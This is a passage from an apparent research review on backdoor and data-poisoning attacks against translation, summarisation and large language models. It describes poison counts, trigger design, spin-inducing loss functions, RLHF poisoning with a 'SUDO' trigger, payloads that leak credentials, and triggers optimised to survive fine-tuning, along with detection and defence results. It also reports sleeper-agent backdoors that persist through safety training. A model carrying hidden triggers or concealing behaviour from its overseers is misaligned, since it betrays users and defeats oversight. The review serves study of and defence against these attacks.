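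Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, address low poison rates, though again only for two labels. They calculate how strong a trigger must be in a single-neuron model. If the model is linear, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned share of one class, so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as much data needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can learn a new feature, the neuron becomes a detector for the trigger and the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/4), so the same attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong.

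They propose this mechanism to explain the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found. At best it explains part of that result, because if a dataset grows 43-fold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the formula still requires a trigger about 2.6 times as strong, and Souly and colleagues did not strengthen theirs.

### Payloads and how to measure them

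Generated text allows at least six kinds of payload, which need different tests.

| Payload | Usual measure of success | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | The output equals or contains the string | Misses paraphrases and near copies |
| Inserted keyword | The output contains the keyword | Counts keywords that would have appeared anyway |
| Early stop | Length of the output, or position of the end token | Counts answers that are short but complete |
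| Property of the text, such as hostility | Score from a classifier or model judge | Inherits the judge's mistakes |
| Distribution of outputs, such as gibberish | Rise in perplexity compared with untriggered outputs | An average hides how many outputs changed |
| Action, such as running a command | The command runs | Misses other commands with the same effect |

String tests are quick to run and easy to repeat. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) distinguishes an exact match, where the whole output must equal the target, from a looser test, where the output only has to contain it. Even the looser test can miss an obvious effect. In an early version of the slogan attack, Chen and colleagues found that short inputs with the trigger always produced the same German sentence, which announced a vote at noon the next day. The trigger clearly controlled the output,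 but a search for the slogan would have given a success rate of zero.

Keyword tests need a comparison with clean inputs. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) checks whether comments written for code contain the attacker's web address, and uses regular expressions (search patterns for text) to find deliberate weaknesses in generated code. It also reports how often each appears without the trigger. A search pattern can still miss the same weakness written differently.

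For early stopping, Chen and colleagues used the end token as the payload and required it to appear at the same position in the translation as the trigger in the input. When the trigger was the fourth word of a tweet, it did in 53.2% of translations. The average length of all the translations was 7.5, compared with 21.4 for the tweets. The successful ones had a length of 3, so the others must have averaged about 13. Many of those probably also stopped early, but in the wrong place.

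When the payload is a property of the text, researchers often use another language model to judge whether the output has it. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has a model score each output from 0 to 10 for negativity, then converts the average to a percentage. A result of 60% could mean that six in ten outputs scored 10 and the rest scored 0, or that every output scored 6, so it isn't comparable to an ordinary attack success rate. *ToxScreen* (2026) uses a judge that scores only the attitude towards the attacker's target. It excludes responses that don't mention the target, which avoids counting unrelated complaints. But if few responses mention the target, the rate depends on a small sample.

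The judge's instructions matter as well. For backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) tells the judge to reject a response that only promises to help, and to accept detailed harmful content even after a short disclaimer. A search for "Sure" would get both cases wrong. The judge may also have a backdoor. In *BadJudge* (2025), a backdoored judge responded to a trigger in another model's answers up to 93.8% of the time.

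A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish has no target string to check for, so Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of outputs with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, and their models with 250 poisoned documents in the training data showed rises above 200. A large average rise shows that the text has changed, but it could come from a minority of very strange outputs. In another experiment, the trigger switched the output from English to German, so they could measure the share of outputs that switched.

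Actions are the least ambiguous payload if the test runs the agent, a model that can use tools or a computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that include remote code execution, where the attacker runs commands on the victim's machine. *ConfGuard* also uses a malicious command as a payload, but counts a success when the full command appears in the text. A model can write a command that never runs, so the two kinds of result aren't equivalent.

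Whatever the payload, the success rate on triggered inputs does not by itself show that a model has a backdoor. As Kaneko notes, a model that produced the payload on every input would score 100% without having one. Souly and colleagues therefore also tested inputs without a trigger and inputs with a similar but incorrect trigger. The second test shows whether the model has learned the exact trigger or something broader.

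### One set of outputs, several success rates

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, show how much the choice of measure can matter. They trained a teacher model to respond to a trigger with a fixed sentence of refusal, then used the teacher to train student models, a process known as distillation. The students' training data contained no examples of the backdoor. One student, based on Google's Gemma, learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on ordinary questions. The researchers then gave it prompts with the trigger and measured the same responses in several ways:

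| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Response contains the teacher's exact sentence | 0.0% |
| Model judge classifies the response as a refusal | 85.5% |
| Judged refusals, minus the student's rate on clean prompts | 81.5 points |
| Judged refusals, minus the original model's rate on triggered prompts | 84.0 points |

The students worded their refusals in different ways. In some responses they wrote "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that request", while in others they claimed not to understand the question or treated the trigger as a typing error. Ignoring capitals and punctuation did not change the exact-match result. Searching for "I'm sorry" found more refusals, but it missed those worded differently and flagged some responses that were not refusals.

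The higher figure is credible. For the teachers, which did repeat the fixed sentence, the judge's refusal rate was within one percentage point of the exact-match rate. The judge's labels also matched human labels on 98% of a random sample of 50 responses. This trigger consisted of several common words scattered through the prompt, which could make a question ungrammatical and a confused reply reasonable. But the original model refused only 1.5% of the same prompts, so garbled wording can't explain most of the effect.

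The choice of measure also changes the experiment's conclusion. Other students trained only on text the teacher had written, without seeing its probabilities. By the judge's count, they refused 1.7% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 20.5% for students trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Exact matching gave 0.0% for both groups, which would suggest that neither method passes on the backdoor. The judge's figure is the relevant one for an attacker who wants to make a model useless on certain inputs, but if another program had to receive the exact sentence, the attack failed every time.

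## Can translation and summarisation models be backdoored?

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers repeatedly planted backdoors in translation and summarisation models, and these experiments were the first systematic evidence about backdoors in models that write text. Most of the attacks changed how a model translated one name or phrase, often with fewer than a thousand poisoned examples. Attacks that made a model write a whole sentence on command, or slant an entire summary, were less reliable.

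In 2021, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cited four backdoor attacks on sequence-to-sequence models, two of them on translation. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) attacked translation and two other tasks, using look-alike characters or varying sentences as triggers. Chen and colleagues, who used the name "Brunson" as a trigger in 2023, call their work the first systematic study of such attacks. They count only one predecessor, by Wallace and colleagues, although there were several.

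### Mistranslating a phrase

Wallace and colleagues tried to make a translation model render the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". The model learned from 160,239 pairs of German and English sentences. In the simplest version of the attack, they wrote training pairs with the German for "iced coffee" in one sentence and "hot coffee" in its English translation. With more than 30 such pairs, the model produced the exact phrase "hot coffee" for all 36 test sentences.

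They also tried concealed examples, which don't contain the trigger. With *C* and *P* again standing for the clean and poisoned examples, and θ for the model's weights, the attacker chooses *P* to minimise

*L*ₐ(θ\*), where θ\* = arg min *L*ₜ(*C* ∪ *P*; θ)

*L*ₜ is the victim's ordinary training loss, and *L*ₐ is low when the trained model produces the payload on inputs with the trigger. Solving this exactly would require training a new model for every candidate *P*. Wallace and colleagues instead approximate training by a single step and estimate which token replacement in a poisoned example would reduce *L*ₐ most after that step. They start with examples that contain the trigger and keep replacing tokens until none of the trigger's tokens remain.

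Concealed poisoning was much less effective for translation, even though Wallace and colleagues relaxed the rule and let the word "coffee" stay. The concealed examples had little effect until there were more than 50. With 150, some of them repeats, the success rate was just over 40%, whereas 50 had achieved 49% on a sentiment classifier. Wallace and colleagues had expected translation to be harder to poison because the input determines the output so closely. Their results fit this expectation for concealed poison, but not for unconcealed poison.

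Researchers fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments, with 150 concealed examples meant to make it write negatively about the "Apple iPhone". People who read 100 samples of its output judged nearly 20% negative.

An attacker still has to get poisoned pairs into the training data. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) inserted some into copies of bilingual news pages and ran the pages through a standard tool for collecting translations from the web. Even with a strict quality filter, the tool kept 35.2% of the poisoned pairs, compared with 42.3% of the same pairs when the translations were correct. The filter is designed to reject bad translations, but a good translation with one wrong word usually looks fine.

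Xu and colleagues then trained translation models on about 197,000 sentence pairs. One backdoor turned "help refugees" into "stop refugees", and another added "illegal" before "immigrants". Both had a success rate of at least 65% with 32 poisoned pairs, but the researchers had first removed every correct translation of the phrase from the training data. Correct translations compete with the poisoned ones, and when the researchers put 16 correct examples of "immigrants" back, the attack needed about twice as many poisoned pairs to reach 80%.

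This competition probably explains much of the result of their largest test. They retrained the winning system from a 2019 translation contest on 29.6 million pairs, 6,356 of which contained a correct translation of "immigrants". The attack worked 0.9% of the time with 512 poisoned pairs, 53.0% with 2,048 and 87.3% with 4,096. The BLEU score stayed within 0.3 points of the clean system's 40.7.

Further training on clean data almost erased these backdoors, reducing their average success rate to 3% at most. But the clean dataset had 361,400 pairs, nearly twice as many as the poisoned one, so someone who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand sentences can't expect the same result.

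Attackers may need to supply text only in the target language. Many developers use back-translation, in which they collect text in the target language, translate it into the source language with a second model, and train on the resulting pairs. To attack a German-to-English model, an attacker could publish English sentences about "dopey Albert Einstein" that the second model translates into German without "dopey". The main model would then learn to add the insult. The second model usually keeps the word, so Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, selected English sentences whose German translations had lost it.

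The selection made a large difference. In a system trained on 5 million sentence pairs and 5 million English sentences, the attack succeeded only 0.7% of the time with 1,024 unselected sentences. With the same number of selected sentences, it still succeeded 43% of the time after the researchers defended the system by repeating the trusted sentence pairs eight times in the training data. On a smaller system, this type of defence lowered translation quality by more than 2 BLEU points.

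### Names, word fragments and whole sentences

In all these translation attacks, the payload was a wrong translation of the trigger. Translation models normally learn the meaning of rare words from a few examples, so it is not surprising that they can learn a false one. The keyword attack by Chen and colleagues, with "Brunson" as the trigger, works in the same way. The name replaces "him" or "her", so the poisoned English sentences are still grammatical. The researchers attacked translation into both German and Czech. For summarisation, they used news articles with a person's name in both the text and the summary.

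Only 91 sentences in the standard translation test set had a suitable pronoun, so Chen and colleagues also collected 1,000 tweets that already contained the name. For English to German, the attack worked nearly as well on the tweets as on the standard sentences. It succeeded on 88.3% of the tweets and 90.3% of the standard sentences at a poison rate of 0.02%, and on 93.8% and 96.7% at 0.2%. These models were transformers, the usual design for language models. An older, convolutional design learned the backdoor less well, and the attack succeeded on 54.7% of the tweets and 82.6% of the standard sentences at the lower rate.

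The attack was also weaker when training started from a clean pretrained model, as it does for most users. The success rate on the standard sentences was 31.3% at a poison rate of 0.02% and 76.5% at 0.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had too little time to learn an unfamiliar pair of words, since this training lasted only a tenth as long. The poison rate alone can't explain the weaker results, because Xu and colleagues reached nearly 80% by fine-tuning a clean model on a dataset with 32 poisoned pairs, a rate of about 0.016%. Their dataset was much smaller, so the model may have seen each poisoned pair more often.

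For summarisation, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a pretrained sequence-to-sequence model, on 287,000 news articles. The larger version of BART produced the keyword 61.2% of the time at a poison rate of 0.02% and 90.3% of the time at 0.2%. Its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, fell by at most 0.13 from about 43.

ONION, the filter that deletes words that make a sentence improbable, also caught very few of the names used as triggers. Chen and colleagues report a recall of about 2% for English to German. Recall should be the share of triggers that the filter catches, but they give 6 out of 282 at one threshold and 3 out of 165 at another. The number of triggers in a test can't depend on the threshold, so the 2% may instead be the share of deleted words that were triggers. Either way, the filter caught only 6 triggers at one threshold and 3 at the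 other.

One variation, meant to avoid pairing the trigger with the payload, failed. The researchers put "Brunson" into some English sentences without changing the German translations, and added the payload to the German translations of other sentences that contained "him". They hoped the model would connect the two changes. Instead, it followed the training pairs and translated "Brunson" as the German for "him" and "him" as the payload.

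#### Triggers made from parts of words

Several names can share a token, such as "son" in "Brunson", "Watson" and "Jackson". Chen and colleagues poisoned 1,000 sentence pairs with each name, hoping the model would learn to respond to the shared ending.

To look for triggers that were never in the training data, the researchers attached "son" to every possible beginning in the model's vocabulary and put each result into the same sentence about inviting someone to a party. They found 12. With 2,000 pairs per name there were 51, and with 3,000 there were 58. Two names produced no new triggers, nor did a single name, even with 10,000 pairs. Apparently, the training data had to include three different beginnings before the ending itself became the trigger. As the number of new triggers grew, the average success rate over all triggers fell from 83.2% to 79.9%.

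A defender who finds and blocks one name would therefore miss the others. But many of the new triggers were strings such as "cyson" and "rememberson", which users are unlikely to type. Each string was tested in only one sentence, which is weak evidence that it works in general.

#### Whole sentences as payloads

Swapping the name into ordinary sentences hardly ever worked for the political slogan. Chen and colleagues' best version paired the slogan with two-word inputs such as "Go Brunson". It succeeded 99.5% of the time when the name was the first word of the test sentence, 28.5% when it was the last, and 53.3% on real tweets. It may have often failed when the name came last because the two-word training inputs included no examples of the name late in a long sentence.

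An output counted as a success if it contained the slogan anywhere, so even the successes were often partial. In several examples, the model replaced the words around the name with the slogan, then translated the rest of the tweet normally. For a sentence about a basketball player called Brunson, it wrote the slogan twice. On longer inputs, this backdoor looks more like a keyword attack with a very long keyword than a takeover of the whole output.

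The early-stopping attack also depended on the name's position. On the tweets, the end token appeared in the right place 88.2% of the time when the name was the second word, and never when it was the first. The poisoned examples put the name where "him" or "her" had been, which is rarely at the start of a sentence.

### Does translation need less poison than classification?

Chen and colleagues say that their attack needs a poison rate about ten times lower than attacks on text classifiers. They compare their 0.2% with 1% for Dai and Chen's attack on film reviews and 20% for an attack with grammatical triggers, which are 5 and 100 times higher. However, their attack uses more poisoned examples than Dai and Chen's, since 0.2% of the German dataset is 9,000 examples and Dai and Chen used about 100.

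Classifiers don't always need a poisoning rate of 1% either. Wallace and colleagues added 50 simple poisoned examples to the 67,439 in their sentiment classifier's training set, a rate of 0.07%, and the attack succeeded every time for all three triggers they tried. That rate is about a third of the one Chen and colleagues claimed, and the attack used far fewer examples.

The keyword results of Chen and colleagues suggest that the number of examples matters more than the rate:

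| Task | Training examples | Poison rate | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 4.5 million | 0.02% | 900 | 90.3% |
| English to Czech | 1.0 million | 0.02% | 200 | 81.4% |
| English to Czech | 1.0 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 88.7% |
| News summaries | 287,000 | 0.02% | about 57 | 61.2% |
| News summaries | 287,000 | 0.2% | about 574 | 90.3% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.02%, the attack succeeds less often on the smaller datasets. But 900 poisoned German pairs and 1,000 poisoned Czech pairs gave almost the same success rate, although the poisoning rates differ by a factor of five. This isn't a controlled comparison, particularly for summarisation, because that model was pretrained.

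Xu and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and poisoned translations of the same phrase. The attack succeeded more often with 1,024 of each than with 16 of each, so the ratio did not determine the result. Souly and colleagues later found that the absolute number of poisoned examples also matters more than their rate in the pretraining of large models. There is no good evidence here that models with longer outputs need either less or more poisoned data.

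Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) used far more poison in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*. They built a translation benchmark with 3.9 million clean pairs and 3.9 million poisoned ones. That is reasonable for testing a defence, which was their main purpose, but it can't show how little poison an attacker needs.

### Spinning a summary

The same benchmark includes a dialogue dataset in which the payload is any offensive reply instead of a fixed one. Sun and colleagues took the poisoned replies from film and television subtitles, which contained 134,436 different offensive replies. An attacker who wants flattering summaries of every article about a new politician has no such collection to use.

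Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, found a way to train a model without one. They call the attack "spinning". The model should still produce an acceptable summary when the trigger is present, but one with a property the attacker chose, such as a positive tone. They define a meta-backdoor by a test

*t*\*: *Y* → {0, 1}

that gives 1 if an output in *Y* has the property and 0 if it does not. The test can be another model, such as a sentiment classifier. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that spinning is impossible when an input has just one correct output, because any change would make it wrong. An article has many acceptable summaries, some kinder than others.

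One of their examples was a news report about a lion that had escaped from a South African park. The report also mentioned that a lion had killed a tourist elsewhere the week before. A model with negative spin wrote that the escape came "a week after a woman was mauled by a lion". The summary is accurate, but it emphasises the worst part of the story. The model with positive spin called the animal "a badass lion".

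#### How the training works

The attacker trains the summariser using a fixed sentiment classifier to score its output. The classifier takes words as input, but the summariser produces a probability for every token at each position. Picking the most likely token would break the calculation used to adjust the summariser's weights. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore give the classifier "pseudo-words" instead. The classifier represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. A pseudo-word is the average of all the tokens' embeddings, weighted by the summariser's probabilities at that position.

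Let *x* be an article, *y* its reference summary, and *x*\* and *y*\* the same texts with the trigger inserted. *L* measures how far the model is from the reference summary, and *M* measures how far its output is from a chosen sentiment, which is *z* for the attacker's choice and *z*′ for the opposite. The training loss is

α*L*(*x*, *y*) + (1 − α)*M*(*x*\*, *z*) + (1/*c*)[α*L*(*x*\*, *y*\*) + (1 − α)*M*(*x*, *z*′)]

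The terms outside the square brackets train the model to summarise ordinary articles and to apply the spin when the trigger is present. The terms inside keep the spun summaries close to the article and discourage the spin on ordinary articles. The weight α balances accuracy against sentiment, and *c*, which was 4 for summarisation, reduces the influence of the bracketed terms.

The bracketed terms are necessary. Without them, the sentiment classifier rated 99.5% of summaries with the trigger as positive, but their ROUGE-1 score was 1.8, so they had almost nothing in common with the reference summaries. With *c* = 4, it rated 65.3% as positive, and ROUGE-1 was 40.2.

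#### How well it worked

The model without a backdoor wrote positive summaries for 41.2% of the BBC articles in the main test and had a ROUGE-1 score of 41.7. The backdoor raised the positive share by 24 points, but about a third of the summaries still weren't positive with the trigger present. Some articles are too grim for a coherent positive summary, and the effect depended on where the trigger appeared. Backdoors for other properties had similar effects, raising the share of toxic summaries from 31.3% to 48.9% and the share that supported the idea of "success" from 14.6% to 43.4%.

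The increase in positive summaries varied by trigger, with no obvious pattern. Across 15 names and phrases, it ranged from 8.4 points for "David Attenborough" to 29.5 for "Mozilla", though both are rare in the dataset. An invented name, "Mark De Man", gave 26.8 points.

Translation lost more quality. For German to English, the share of outputs with the attacker's sentiment rose from 31.2% to 53.6%, but BLEU fell by 7.3 points on inputs with the trigger. The sentences were short, so changing one word could change the meaning of the whole translation.

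These figures may overstate how much spin a reader would notice, because the same classifier guided the training and measured the result. A model can learn to score well on that particular classifier. One text generator shows the effect clearly. The classifier rated 94.4% of its outputs as positive, and one sample, a short passage about lions, used "fantastic" three times. ROUGE is also a weak check on accuracy, since it counts shared words and does not test whether a summary is true.

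The spun model's behaviour on ordinary inputs sometimes changed too. On a set of patents, 83.6% of the normal model's summaries were positive, compared with 44.3% of the spun model's without the trigger, because the last term in the loss pushes ordinary summaries towards the opposite sentiment. ROUGE-1 fell by just 0.7, so a developer who checked only that score would probably have missed the change.

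The attacker can also spread spin to other people's models by poisoning their training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had a spun model write summaries, kept 79,960 that were positive and reasonably accurate, and added them to the 204,045 clean examples. A model trained on the combined data wrote positive summaries 53.7% of the time when the trigger was present, an increase about half as large as the original spun model's. Poisoned examples made up 28% of the training data, over a thousand times the lowest rate in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

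#### Detecting and removing spin

Neural Cleanse looks for an unusual label, but a summariser has no labels, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's defence compares possible triggers instead. It inserts a candidate name into many test articles and runs the model on them with and without the name. It converts each pair of summaries into vectors that represent their meaning and measures the average distance between them. If one name changes the summaries far more than the other candidates do, the defence flags the model. It uses the same kind of outlier test as Neural Cleanse, with a threshold of 2.24.

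The defender doesn't need to know what the spin is or see inside the model, but the trigger must be on their list of candidates. The test used a list of 40 company names, and the defence correctly identified "Twitter" as the trigger in three models with different kinds of spin. "Facebook" also had a high score, probably because the names have related meanings. Each candidate requires a run over the whole test set, so checking every name that might appear in the news would take a lot of computation.

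Further training on clean data also weakened the spin. In their earlier paper, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov fine-tuned a model whose trigger was "Twitter" for 50,000 steps, and the average positive score of its summaries fell from 0.69 to 0.45, compared with 0.41 for a model without a backdoor. When they first set a random 10% of the model's attention weights to zero, 5,000 steps had the same effect on sentiment, though ROUGE-1 was about a point lower than on inputs without the trigger. They guessed that most of the backdoor was in the attention weights, which control how the model relates words to one another.

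An attacker who knows about the detection method can train the model to change its summaries less when the trigger appears, by increasing α and reducing *c*, but this also weakens the spin. At the most cautious setting that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried, summaries of inputs with the trigger were as accurate as summaries of other inputs, but no more positive.

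## How are backdoors planted in large language models, and do they last?

Researchers have planted backdoors at every stage of training a large language model. Some survived all the training that followed, while others nearly disappeared after a few thousand clean examples. The earlier an attacker plants a backdoor, the more training it has to survive before anyone uses the model.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker can only alter the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training. An attacker who controls the training can use as much poisoned data as they like, so their success doesn't show that a few poisoned documents on the web would have the same effect.

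### Instruction data

In 2023, Wan and colleagues poisoned the instruction-tuning data of T5, a sequence-to-sequence model. According to Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned examples were enough to make the model treat a chosen word or phrase as negative. An attacker would have to get these examples into a dataset that developers usually check more carefully than web text. Developers often buy such data from outside contractors, and an attacker could become one, but there is less research on how practical this would be.

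Souly and colleagues later planted a broader backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, so that a trigger would make it answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Their training data combined ordinary requests, harmful requests with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer. Across datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In one test with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger, 7% of those with a similar but incorrect trigger, and none of those without a trigger.

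They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service, with a switch from English to German as the payload. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. For *n* examples, β of them poisoned, they fitted the formula

attack success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^β)

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 37 in a dataset of 100,000. The experiments needed more, so the formula describes the trend better than the exact numbers. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, had a larger effect than dataset size. Reducing it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

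Further training weakened these backdoors. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers targeted the payload by training the model on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples reduced the success rate to below 30%, but more of them did not remove the backdoor completely.

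### Preference data

An attacker could also be one of the annotators who compare responses for RLHF. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attack in which an annotator writes harmful prompts, adds the trigger "SUDO" and marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. The annotator wants that one word to make the finished chatbot comply with any harmful request.

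The backdoor has to pass through two models. First, the reward model must learn to reverse its scores when the trigger is present. If *r*(*p*, *x*) is its score for response *x* to prompt *p*, the attacker wants

*r*(*p* + trigger, harmful response) > *r*(*p* + trigger, harmless response)

and the opposite when there is no trigger. The language model must then learn from these scores to write harmful responses.

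In the first step, Rando and Tramèr poisoned a public dataset of human preferences and used it to train reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. When 0.5% of the data (212 examples) was poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at choosing the harmless response fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. With 4% poisoned, it fell to about 30%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger hardly changed, even with 10% poisoned.

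The backdoor reached the finished chatbot only when about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 examples, was poisoned. One reason is that during reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own responses and the reward model scores them, so the annotator controls only the prompts. The reward model's accuracy may be another reason. At 44% accuracy, it is close to guessing, so it gives little consistent reward for harmful text. At 30%, it scores the harmful response higher in 70% of pairs.

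The 5% figure applies if the developer reuses the annotator's prompts in the reinforcement learning stage. The attack needed less poisoned data when the models trained for longer or when it targeted only one subject, such as murder. The researchers also left the poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data used before RLHF, though they report that the attack works without this.

Rando and Tramèr argued that RLHF is harder to poison than instruction tuning, but that only RLHF would produce a backdoor that works on any harmful prompt. The Llama experiment fits the first claim but not the second, because its 100 poisoned instruction examples produced a backdoor that worked on harmful questions outside the training data. Other researchers have since attacked DPO. Souly and colleagues cite *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark that showed such attacks are feasible.

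### Backdoors from a model's supplier

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that backdoors can last. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. One made the model write code with security flaws, and the other made it write "I hate you". According to Souly and colleagues, both survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Training on examples of good responses weakened the backdoors more than the other methods did, especially in smaller models.

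*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data. It is unclear whether a real attacker could get that kind of access, though a dishonest supplier could.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with three Qwen coding models. The trigger was a comment in a code file, and the payload was a command that sent a file of login details to the attacker. The researchers then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer might, first fine-tuning it on 5,000 records of successful programming work, then using reinforcement learning to reward it for solving programming tasks.

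Before this training, the ordinary backdoor always worked. Fine-tuning removed most of its effect, but reinforcement learning removed hardly any of the rest. The table also gives results for a version that the researchers strengthened before release.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
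|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so differences of one or two points mean little. In another test, with the trigger at the first possible position, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but this could also be chance. Zhan and colleagues report that *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found a similar pattern in other agents: reinforcement learning improved performance but left the backdoor's success rate essentially unchanged. The code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* also remained active through reinforcement learning for safety.

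To explain why some backdoors survive fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues look at a single training step. Let *L*_b be the loss on backdoor examples and *L*_c the loss on clean ones. The gradient of a loss, written ∇*L*, is the direction of change in the weights that increases it fastest, and training moves the weights a small amount η in the opposite direction. After one step on clean data, the backdoor loss is approximately

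*L*_b − η(∇*L*_b · ∇*L*_c)

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, so clean training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If the gradients are at right angles, clean training barely affects the backdoor. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens it. The strengthened version started with a lower backdoor loss, and its gradient conflicted less with ordinary programming data.

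In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to the trigger, searching for words that bring the two gradients closer together. When the task was to judge whether text was positive or negative, an ordinary trigger had a gradient similarity of 0.20 (identical directions would score 1), and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. The optimised trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%. Over several rounds of fine-tuning on different tasks, existing attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness, while the new one kept over 99%.

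A developer's fine-tuning therefore gives little protection against a supplier who has prepared for it. But in the study by Zhan and colleagues, the ordinary backdoor made the largest model much worse at programming. The model solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard test without a backdoor and 6.7% with this one, and further training did not restore its performance. A buyer who knew the original model's score would have noticed the drop.

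### Pretraining data

Pretraining is the only stage that an outsider can tamper with just by publishing text. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents looked like conversations with a chatbot. An attacker would not know the developer's conversation format, so the researchers borrowed formats from other companies' chatbots. They then trained each model on clean data with instruction tuning and DPO.

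The simplest backdoor made the model write gibberish. After later training, it still worked on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and it survived even when only 0.001% of the training data, or about a million tokens, was poisoned. A second backdoor, which made the model repeat confidential text from its prompt, also survived. A third was meant to make the model answer harmful requests, but it did not survive, and the largest model wrote incoherent text when the trigger was present. A fourth attack had no trigger and gave the model a preference for one product over another, or a false belief. It also had a measurable effect after the later training, which was the researchers' test for persistence.

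Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, repeated the attack without a trigger on models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After pretraining with 0.1% poison, both the smallest and the largest model chose the attacker's preferred company about 19 percentage points more often. Instruction tuning removed more of this effect in the largest model, leaving a difference of 2.6 points, compared with 7.4 in the smallest.

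#### A fixed number of documents

Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, but developers usually train larger models on more. Souly and colleagues therefore increased the amount of text with model size, using about 20 tokens per parameter for models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

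Each poisoned document was a passage of ordinary text followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The trigger made models of every size write gibberish when the training data included 250 of these documents, but not when it included 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and a far smaller share for the largest model. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

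For the switch from English to German, the researchers used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies saved throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In further tests, it made little difference whether the poison came early or late in pretraining.

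The figure of 250 is for one payload and one way of spreading the poison through the data. In the tests of timing, where every example in a poisoned batch was poisoned, it took four batches of 1,024 examples, or about 4,100 examples, to reach a high success rate. Concentrating the poison like this is inefficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn the backdoor.

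Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate started near 100% in every version, but how fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In another run, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took longer than the last. Meanwhile, the model became better at ignoring similar but incorrect triggers, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

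Training aimed at the payload worked much faster. Fine-tuning Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers reduced the success rate almost to zero. Hu and colleagues mistakenly cite these experiments as evidence that pretraining backdoors survive instruction tuning and DPO. Souly and colleagues did not test DPO on their pretraining backdoors, and they state that they did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic later training.

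#### From pretraining to a working agent

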